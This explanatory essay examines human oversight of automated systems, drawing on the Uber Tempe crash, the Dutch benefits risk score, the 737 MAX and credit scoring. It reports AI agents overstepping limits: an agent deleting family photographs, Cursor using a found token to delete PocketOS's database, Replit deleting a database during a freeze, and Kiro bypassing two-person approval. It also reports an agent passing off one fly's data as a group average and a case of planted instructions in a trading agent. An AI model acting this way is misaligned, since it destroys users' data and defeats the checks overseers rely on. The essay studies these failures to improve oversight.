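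The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March. By early December 2026 the NTSB had not announced a probable cause for the January incident. That isn't unusually slow, since Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

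### The Dutch risk score

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a self-learning model that the tax authority used from 2013 to score applications by the risk that they were incorrect. Officials then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

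One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

Suppose two applications receive the same high score, the first because the parents claimed more hours of childcare than the nursery recorded, and the second largely because the applicant is a foreign national. An official who sees only that both are high-risk has to search each file for an unspecified problem, and may well assume that the computer has found something. Even a more conscientious official wouldn't learn from the score that nationality had raised it. If the official were also shown the reasons, they could check the hours in the first application and object to the selection of the second.

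But the officials had the applications and could ask parents for documents, so they could check whether an application was correct without knowing the reason for its score. Not knowing the reason mainly kept them from noticing that the selection was unfair, which was only part of the scandal.

Much of the harm came after the selection or had nothing to do with the score. The tax authority often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small paperwork mistake, and many families came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childminding agency. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of a parliamentary committee of inquiry, found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. Showing officials the reasons for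 each score would have exposed one injustice but wouldn't have changed the repayment rules.

### What the user of an AI agent sees

A Dutch official had a file to read, whereas the user of an AI agent often sees little more than a summary. The agent may take dozens of steps in files and programs that the user never opens. The user can compare the summary with the original request, but if the summary leaves out a wrong step, it looks the same as a summary of good work.

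*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the New York research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary laboratory tasks. They run each task under fixed conditions and examine the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously.

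In one task, an agent had to measure how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The correct method is to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those figures across the group. The agent delivered a tidy file with values inside the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first considered the run a success. When they went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly's data for the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

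Suppose three flies move at 10, 14 and 18 millimetres per second, an average of 14. An agent that uses only the second fly also reports 14, so even a careful check of the output file won't reveal the shortcut. On the next set of flies, the agent might use the one that moves at 10 and report the wrong average. The laboratory found the problem because it had kept a record of the agent's steps and somebody read it. People who use an agent to save time are less likely to read such a record.

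Passi and Singh list four things that effective oversight of an agent requires: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of what it does, control over how it works, and timely intervention. In the systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. They say this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done, and because the market rewards products that finish a task without interrupting the user. As a result, operators may be able to pause an agent without being able to tell when they should.

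In 38 of 695 publicly recorded incidents, Wang and colleagues found that users couldn't tell what an agent was doing, had done or was about to do. The 38 were split equally between systems with low and high autonomy. With low autonomy, the hidden part was typically a single action or setting, as when an Alexa speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. With high autonomy, it could be a whole course of work. In one case, an attacker planted instructions in an agent that traded cryptocurrency, and nobody noticed them until about $106,000 had left the wallet.

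### The deleted photographs

One of the 38 incidents happened to Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in California, in February 2026. Nearly everything known about it comes from his posts. He asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to tidy his wife's desktop. In a post quoted by dev.ua, he wrote that the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files and that he gave it. The agent then deleted a folder that held about 15 years of family photographs.

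Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes the agent's explanation from a screenshot. While reorganising the photographs, it had run a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, on a folder it had mistakenly treated as separate and empty. The photographs weren't in the computer's trash. Wang and colleagues don't mention that Davidov got the photographs back. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* (2026), Apple's support staff helped him recover them through a feature of its online storage service.

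Davidov had approved deleting temporary files, as almost anyone would have. By his account, the request didn't mention the photographs. It isn't clear whether the agent displayed the destructive command before running it, but even a prompt for that step might not have helped. A prompt based on the agent's own description would have requested permission to delete an empty folder, whether or not the folder was empty. The valve light at Three Mile Island had a similar defect, because it showed the control system's command rather than the valve's position.

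A prompt that checked the disk could have distinguished the two states. It might have read "This folder contains 8,000 files" (an invented figure), and most people would have stopped there.

Davidov could, however, have moved the photographs elsewhere or made a separate backup before he started, since users choose which folder Claude Cowork may access, as dev.ua explains. Afterwards he advised others not to let the agent touch anything that is hard to repair. This is good advice, but many competent users would probably not have thought of it in the first weeks of a product advertised for this kind of chore. He could not control the mistaken deletion once the work had begun, but he had chosen to give the agent access to the only convenient copy.

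### Whether it helps to show more

Showing the operator more information may not be enough to fix these problems, because people can read only so much. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked the position of one valve, but they also had too much information overall. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

AI agents can give an operator far more information than a control room does. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two cities where American presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the question, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, which is probably longer than a person with a list of the birthplaces and a map would need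 to find the answer.

Watching the steps as they happen is even harder, because the plan keeps changing while the user is trying to understand it. Passi and Singh accept that agents are much less useful if people have to review every action. They recommend "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, meaning a few cues that let a user recognise a serious failure in time to act.

The overload objection is a good argument against showing everything, but a much weaker one against replacing an uninformative signal with an informative one. A light wired to the valve's actual position would have taken up no more of the panel than the existing light. A Dutch official would have needed only one extra line to learn which factors had raised a score, and Davidov would have needed only one number.

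A simple graph can give an operator enough information to spot an error. In one biology task, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked the work with a graph of the positions of the tips of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong at an earlier stage, and a person who knows how flies walk can see it at a glance.

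Another error doesn't show up in the same graph. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video zero and others number it one. An agent that moves data between the two without correcting for this can attach every label to the wrong frame, and the lines will still alternate and look plausible. Ryo knew about the problem and could look for it. A computer could also check for it automatically, for instance by comparing a known event's frame number in both files, and the operator would need to see something only if the numbers differed.

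Designers can choose such cues only for failures they have thought of, and nobody had planned a display for an agent that passes off one fly as a whole group. Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute, since Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. An agent that has mistaken a full folder for an empty one will probably repeat the mistake in its summary. The complete log is therefore worth keeping even if no user could follow it live, and the scientists needed it to find out about the fly.

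## How much time the operator has

A display can show exactly the right thing and still come too late. The links in the chain of oversight from noticing onwards all take time. Together they have to fit within the time budget, which is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent the harm:

time to notice + understand + choose + act + take effect ≤ time budget

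Suppose a chemical tank will overflow 60 seconds after an alarm sounds, and the inlet valve takes 25 seconds to close. The operator has 35 seconds for everything else. If it takes 10 seconds to find the tank on the screen, 20 to confirm that the alarm is genuine and 10 to choose and press the right button, the tank overflows even though nobody made a mistake. Either a faster operator or a valve that closed five seconds sooner would have prevented the overflow.

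A warning is usable only if the operator can perceive it. If a computer detects a problem four seconds before it sounds an alarm, an operator who depends on the alarm cannot use those four seconds. But the first usable warning does not have to be an alarm, since a driver watching the road may see the danger before an alarm sounds.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have closely studied how quickly drivers react when a self-driving car meets a situation it can't handle and asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In the review, takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. This includes the time to notice, understand, choose and begin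 to act, but not the time the car needs to slow down or turn.

Liang and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, which found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Four vehicle manufacturers reported faster takeovers. Their averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the average over all 1,143 cases was 1.14 seconds. Many of those drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road.

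The review's examples show how much the times vary, both between situations and between drivers in the same situation:

| Drivers and situation | Average takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All ages, watching a video, urgent request by light and vibration | 1.88 s | 0.80 s |
| Young, no other task, urgent request, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Young, no other task, urgent request, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
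| Young, reading, request not urgent | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Older, reading, request not urgent | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |

Takeover times are typically skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest. If the young readers' times follow a log-normal curve, a standard shape for skewed data, a time budget equal to their average would be too short for about 40% of them. One in 20 would need at least seven seconds to begin taking over. Experimenters commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds in total, so the slowest 5% would have no time left for the car to respond.

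Liang and colleagues therefore propose setting the budget as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies that let them calculate both, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. If the request comes much earlier than that, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

Drivers also take over faster when they have less time. In one experiment, they took over after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds to respond, and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. Hurried drivers tend to overreact, so a company can't conclude from quick reactions in its tests that it has given people enough time.

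### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. One operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

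| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
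| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software therefore tracked her for about four seconds without predicting that she would enter the car's lane.

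Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared false alarms would make its cars brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software could recheck the hazard, or the operator could take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had designed the software to sound an alert in that case and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

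Nobody could have prevented the crash by responding to the alert. The shortest average response time in any study in Liang and colleagues' review is more than three times the 0.2 seconds available, and it doesn't include braking. The operator began to steer 0.18 seconds after the alert, but she had looked up earlier and was probably reacting to seeing Herzberg.

An alert at the start of the pause would hardly have helped either. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 70 feet to stop, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds without braking. An operator who heard an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have had to brake fully within a tenth of a second to stop in time. A slower response might still have reduced the impact speed.

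The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set both to switch off whenever its software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver had not responded, the car would have avoided her in 17 variations and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

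Volvo stood to benefit from that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a test track with a standard car of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. By December 2018, Uber and Volvo had solved both technical problems, and Uber resumed testing with Volvo's braking switched on.

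### Whether an attentive operator could have avoided the crash

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond. That would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

When the software first detected Herzberg, the car was still in a curve and coming out from under an overpass, where even careful drivers may not look beyond their own lane. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was 243 feet away and had just entered the lane to its left. The NTSB calculated that the car would have stopped in time if full braking had begun within the next 1.9 seconds. That estimate seems cautious because it appears to subtract the whole braking time from the time to impact, although a car takes longer to cover the same distance when braking than when it keeps its speed. With a stopping distance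 of 70 feet, the operator would have had about 2.7 seconds to begin full braking.

Herzberg becomes visible in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video suggests. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. The officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for, so an operator at normal speed might have noticed Herzberg later. Still, 637 feet is more than twice the distance from the end of the curve to the point of impact.

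The NTSB's estimate is for an attentive driver, but an attentive operator might have reacted later. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so an operator who saw a person in the next lane might have waited to see whether the software would brake. A one-second wait would have reduced the available time from 2.7 seconds to 1.7, which is more than the manufacturers' average takeover time of 1.14 seconds but less than the 2.72-second average across studies. However, Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, whom they encountered routinely, and the operator in Tempe had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but with less time to spare than the NTSB's conclusion suggests.

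The operator was not paying attention. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, although Uber banned phone use at the wheel. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records show no such activity. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide.

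The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less after long experience of it working well. Other contributing factors included Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

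Uber had made continuous attention more important and harder to sustain. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one ready to take over driving and the other recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or object to the operator using a phone.

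The cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors seldom reviewed the footage, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Even with such rare checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

The result of the substitution test depends on when the substitute takes over. A substitute who arrives as the alert sounds can do nothing, while one who has been watching the road since the curve can probably stop the car. One who works the same job alone for months, with little supervision, may also stop watching at some point, as the 18 violations suggest. The violations don't show that most operators would have streamed a show for a whole trip, and the operator herself chose to do that. But Uber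 knew from its disciplinary records that operators were using their phones, and it still relied on one person's uninterrupted attention after switching off the car's emergency braking.

### The nine-second deletion at PocketOS

Software can cause harm in a single step, leaving the operator no time to react. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

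PocketOS's founder described what happened in a post the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It searched for another credential and found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

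The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for someone who first had to discover that the database was gone. But Railway offered no way to reverse the command, so someone would have had to stop the agent before it sent it. The command identified the database's storage only by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", and few people could have told from that code that the agent was about to delete live data instead of a test copy.

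Crane could not have reacted in time, but he had some control over how he prepared. He says Railway didn't warn him how much the token allowed. A Railway employee replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the company hadn't made the right choice obvious (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Another competent founder could easily have picked the same token. Crane's failure to keep a recent backup with another company is harder to excuse, since the newest copy he could restore himself was three months old.

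Railway later recovered the data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. But on the Saturday after the deletion, before the data was recovered, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

An operator can still limit the damage by stopping an agent that causes harm gradually. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent running on Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, stopping it after ten seconds would have limited the loss to about 4,800 files. At PocketOS, a single command deleted everything, so stopping the agent afterwards would have saved nothing.

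### Approval and undo

When the operator has almost no time to respond, training and louder alarms can't solve the problem, because no one can react instantly. The designer has to give the operator more time. If the machine can't act without approval, the operator can take as long as necessary to check the action, though this delays the action. If the operator can undo the action, they can still correct a mistake for some time afterward.

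Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave customers who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a program that sent the same instruction directly deleted the data at once. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to direct instructions. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so under the new rule he would have had almost two days left to reverse it. Abdelwahab summarises the principle as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

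An agent's action can be undone only if somebody notices the damage in time. Two days is plenty of time to notice damage to a database that customers use every morning, but probably not to an archive that people open once a year. Some actions, such as sending confidential records to a stranger, can't be undone, so they need approval beforehand. A company can let an agent make reversible changes without asking each time.

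The approval also has to come from a person. An agent that can send a delete command can usually send a "yes" as well, so Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as a reply to a text message. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which assesses the PocketOS incident as a possible insurance loss, likewise recommends independent approval for any agent with technical access to live credentials, deletion commands or backups. It also recommends that the hosting company keep backups where the same deletion can't reach them.

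Written instructions to the agent are a poor substitute for these controls. According to Crane, the instructions for PocketOS's agent prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure in July 2025, when an agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on all changes. The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

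The car in Tempe couldn't wait for approval while travelling at 44 mph, and nobody can undo a collision. In the last second, only automatic braking could have acted fast enough. Uber could have given the operator more time by driving more slowly, as it did when it resumed testing at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, with the same brakes and 243 feet, an operator would have about 6 seconds to begin braking instead of 2.7.

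Even a rule that requires human approval fails if the agent has enough access to get around it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which Amazon's agent Kiro was using an engineer's elevated access to fix a bug. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, but the agent bypassed this requirement and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

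## Whether the operator's decision changes the outcome

An operator can have the right information in time and still have no influence, because the result would be the same whatever they decided. The obvious case is a program that displays "Are you sure?" and continues after either answer. The problem is harder to spot when both buttons work but the operator always has good reason to press the same one, or when the machine accepts a stop command but keeps running.

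### Questions that can change the result

Chiodo and colleagues model a human-in-the-loop system as an oracle machine, a concept from the mathematics of what programs can and can't compute. The program runs until it needs an answer it can't calculate, then writes down a question and pauses. The human acts as the oracle and replaces the question with an answer, and the program continues from there. The model doesn't require the human to be right or even consistent.

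A question is a *real query* if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. If a navigation program asks whether the driver likes motorways but suggests the same route either way, its question is not a real query.

Whether a question is real can depend on the other questions. Suppose a program is trying to guess the sum of two unknown whole numbers. It first asks whether the first number is even, and the answer rules out no totals. It then asks whether the second is even, and the two answers together determine whether the total is even or odd. By the definition, only the second question is real, yet its answer would be useless without the first. Measuring an operator's influence therefore requires studying the whole process, not just a list of the prompts.

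The three setups differ in the number of real queries to the human. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate them with a program that plans car journeys. In trivial monitoring, there are no real queries. The driver enters a start and a destination, and the program presents one route to take or ignore. An endpoint action has exactly one, at the end. The program offers the fastest, most fuel-efficient and most reliable routes, and the driver's choice is the final result. In an involved interaction, the driver might begin with "I want to visit my sibling". The program asks when, what the driver needs to bring and who else is coming, and each answer affects the next question. The program may then recommend the train, or a different day closer to the sibling's birthday.

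Asking an operator more questions doesn't necessarily give them more influence. Twenty fixed yes-or-no questions are mathematically almost equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) routes, but only the questions are practical for a driver, who can't read a list of a million routes. A company can also add questions that make the operator look busy, by asking for an answer the program could compute itself, such as one plus one, or for a judgement the program then doesn't use.

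Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interactions because the operator gets more chances to notice a problem and each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, though it becomes somewhat less clear who is responsible. They argue this from the model and haven't tested it on people.

The model can also mislead because it doesn't count a halt as a result, even though the operator can always halt the machine. This makes sense for a route planner, but it also means that a user who can only approve or refuse an agent's request to delete a folder counts as trivially monitoring, even though the user's answer determines whether the files are deleted. "Trivial" describes how little the person shapes the machine's work, and Chiodo and colleagues call the power to stop the machine a crucial safety role.

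### A person who applies a threshold

Suppose a bank clerk sees a credit score for each applicant, approves everyone with 600 or more and refuses everyone else. The bank appears to have built an endpoint action, since the approve and refuse buttons both work, but it could replace the clerk with one line of code and every applicant would get the same answer. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as slipping back into trivial monitoring.

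The definition of a real query doesn't quite capture the problem. Whether a query is real depends on what the program would do with each possible answer, and a refusal at 640 would have taken effect. The clerk's query is therefore real by this definition even though the clerk isn't deciding anything, and the bank has to watch the clerk at work to find that out. Perfect agreement with the score doesn't prove it, since a clerk who studied every file and reached the same conclusions would leave the same record. The bank could tell the two kinds of clerk apart by adding a few files with deliberately wrong scores.

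The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this kind of reliance on a score in December 2023. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other clients. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

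That last point mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In principle, the article prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the bank made the only decision, SCHUFA had merely prepared it.

The CJEU disagreed. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score, and that SCHUFA calculates its scores automatically. It also found that the score affects people significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The score itself is therefore an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

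The judges also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not officially have made a decision. She could not get one from the bank either, because a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated her score.

The CJEU did not decide that SCHUFA had violated the GDPR, although Chiodo and colleagues write that the courts found it had. The GDPR's prohibition has exceptions, for instance if the person explicitly consents or if national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the CJEU left the administrative court in Wiesbaden to assess whether German law contains a valid exception.

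The judges didn't examine how any bank employee worked. According to a 2023 analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, their conclusion depends on the German court's factual finding about refusals. A score that banks regularly overruled would presumably not count as a decision. The finding also covers only low scores. A bank may still closely examine the income of someone with a good score, so the same loan officer could have real influence on the outcome for some applicants and almost none for people like OQ.

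Chiodo and colleagues suggest that an involved interaction would have kept SCHUFA outside Article 22. The lender could have been prompted to say whether an applicant's postcode was relevant, or what should stand in for a missing credit history. This might help, but a busy loan officer could also answer those questions by rule, as Chiodo and colleagues partly concede. An officer who always answers "no" to the postcode question only adds another fixed rule to the system.

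### Measuring the operator's share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to quantify an operator's influence, based on how much uncertainty about the final action remains once the machine's output is known. The operator's share is zero if no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the output doesn't help predict the action.

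Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, which for an action X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible action. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that is certain has an entropy of 0. If X is the action the operator selects and Y is the machine's output, the operator's share is

H(X|Y) ÷ H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) ÷ H(X)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains when Y is known, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together.

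Suppose a machine recommends approving half of loan applications and refusing the rest, and a loan officer overrules 10% of each. The four combinations of advice and action then have probabilities of 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%, which gives H(X,Y) = 1.469 bits. H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit, so the officer's share is (1.469 − 1) ÷ 1, or about 47%.

| Recommendations the officer overrules | Officer's share |
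|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 45% | 99% |
| 50% | 100% |
| All | 0% |

An officer who follows nine recommendations in ten thus gets credit for nearly half of the outcome. In the bottom rows, an officer who tosses a coin has a share of 100%, while one who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has a share of zero, despite changing every decision. The share measures how independent a person's actions are of the machine, not whether they are any good. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, who followed 55% of the advice they got, would score about 99% if the advice was evenly split, but they still didn't stop the discrimination.

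The measure also doesn't account for the stakes of each decision. If the officer in the example overruled only one recommendation in 10,000, the share would be about 0.15%, even if that one decision prevented a disaster. A low share is therefore not a sign of failure for an operator whose job is to catch rare emergencies.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon system. The machine classifies each object it detects as a target or not, and the operator, who has separate information about the object, makes the final decision. For example, the machine might use electromagnetic signals while the operator looks at a picture. Each has a sensitivity, which is how far apart targets and harmless objects typically appear to it or them, relative to random variation.

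If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero. The operator in this calculation is perfectly rational, has full authority to overrule the machine and knows exactly how good it is. The share is low because an operator who knows that the machine is far better has little reason to disagree with it. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is between 40% and 60% when both are good, and between 60% and 80% when both are poor.

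A rational operator contributes more if they weigh the possible mistakes differently from the machine's designers. An operator who thinks that hitting a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed will distrust the machine's advice to fire, however good its sensors are. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, a very large difference in weighting raises the operator's contribution from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%. This is a decent argument for keeping people in the loop for their values, even when the machine is better at recognising targets.

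These calculations assume an ideal operator. Real people may overrule a good machine too often, which would increase their share but worsen the results. The model also leaves out time, so it gives the same share to an operator who must press a button to fire as to one who must press a button to prevent firing, though the second can lose all influence by being two seconds late.

### The milk tank that was not empty

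A share of zero can occur in an ordinary workplace. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies an Israeli dairy with 30 large milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors short-circuits and reports a full container as empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

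Each container empties 4.8 times a day on average, so there are about 3,900 true alerts for every false one. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. If an alert arrives and the operator believes the container is still full, the probability that it is empty is still 99.775%, because false alerts are so rare. Going to look takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the container is empty. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels.

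- Expected cost of going to look: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels
- Expected cost of flushing at once: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels

The operator should therefore press the button every time, even when in doubt. The sensor's signal is then enough to predict the action, so H(X|Y) and the operator's share are both zero. The substitution test leads to a similar conclusion, because another competent operator with the same information would also have flushed the tank.

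The result depends on that 90%, which is an average over good and bad memories. With the other figures unchanged, going to look becomes worthwhile once the operator's belief is right about 99.8% of the time. Someone who had filled the container half an hour earlier might well be that certain, since a full one lasts about four hours. In one of the scenarios that Douer and colleagues put to the dairy's staff, a shift manager had done this but was away from the control room when the alert came, so the operator on duty didn't have the one piece of information that would have justified ignoring the sensor.

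A different measure, which Douer and Meyer describe but reject for designing systems, gives the opposite result. It applies to a single past event. If N other things would have had to be different for the person's action to matter, the person's share is 1 ÷ (N + 1). At the dairy N is zero, because the milk would have been fine if the operator hadn't pressed the button, so the share is 100%. Both numbers are correct, because the operator's action ruined the milk and having an operator there gave the dairy no protection.

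### The Boeing 737 MAX

The dairy's operator never tried to overrule the machine. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners did, repeatedly, and 346 people died.

The plane had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the nose indicated that the plane was pointing too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could set it off. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals, and Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes it as largely unknown before the first crash.

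In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS, an automated system that pushed the plane's nose down. The pilots kept bringing the nose back up, but each correction worked for only a few seconds before MCAS activated again. They had a control that worked, but it didn't remove the cause, and nobody had told them what that was.

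In the following weeks, regulators ordered airlines to give their pilots Boeing's instructions for this situation. According to Aviation Week, these were written instructions, not formal training. Pilots were to switch off the electric motors that move the tail, which also disables MCAS, then turn a wheel in the cockpit by hand to adjust the tail.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi. In Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max* (2022), Ethiopia's transport minister explains that a sensor failed immediately after take-off, and that MCAS, an automated flight-control system, then repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilot lost control. The crew switched off the motors MCAS used to tilt the tail, but it was already tilted. The first officer tried to move it back with the hand wheel and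 couldn't, because the air was pressing too hard on the tail. The motors later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

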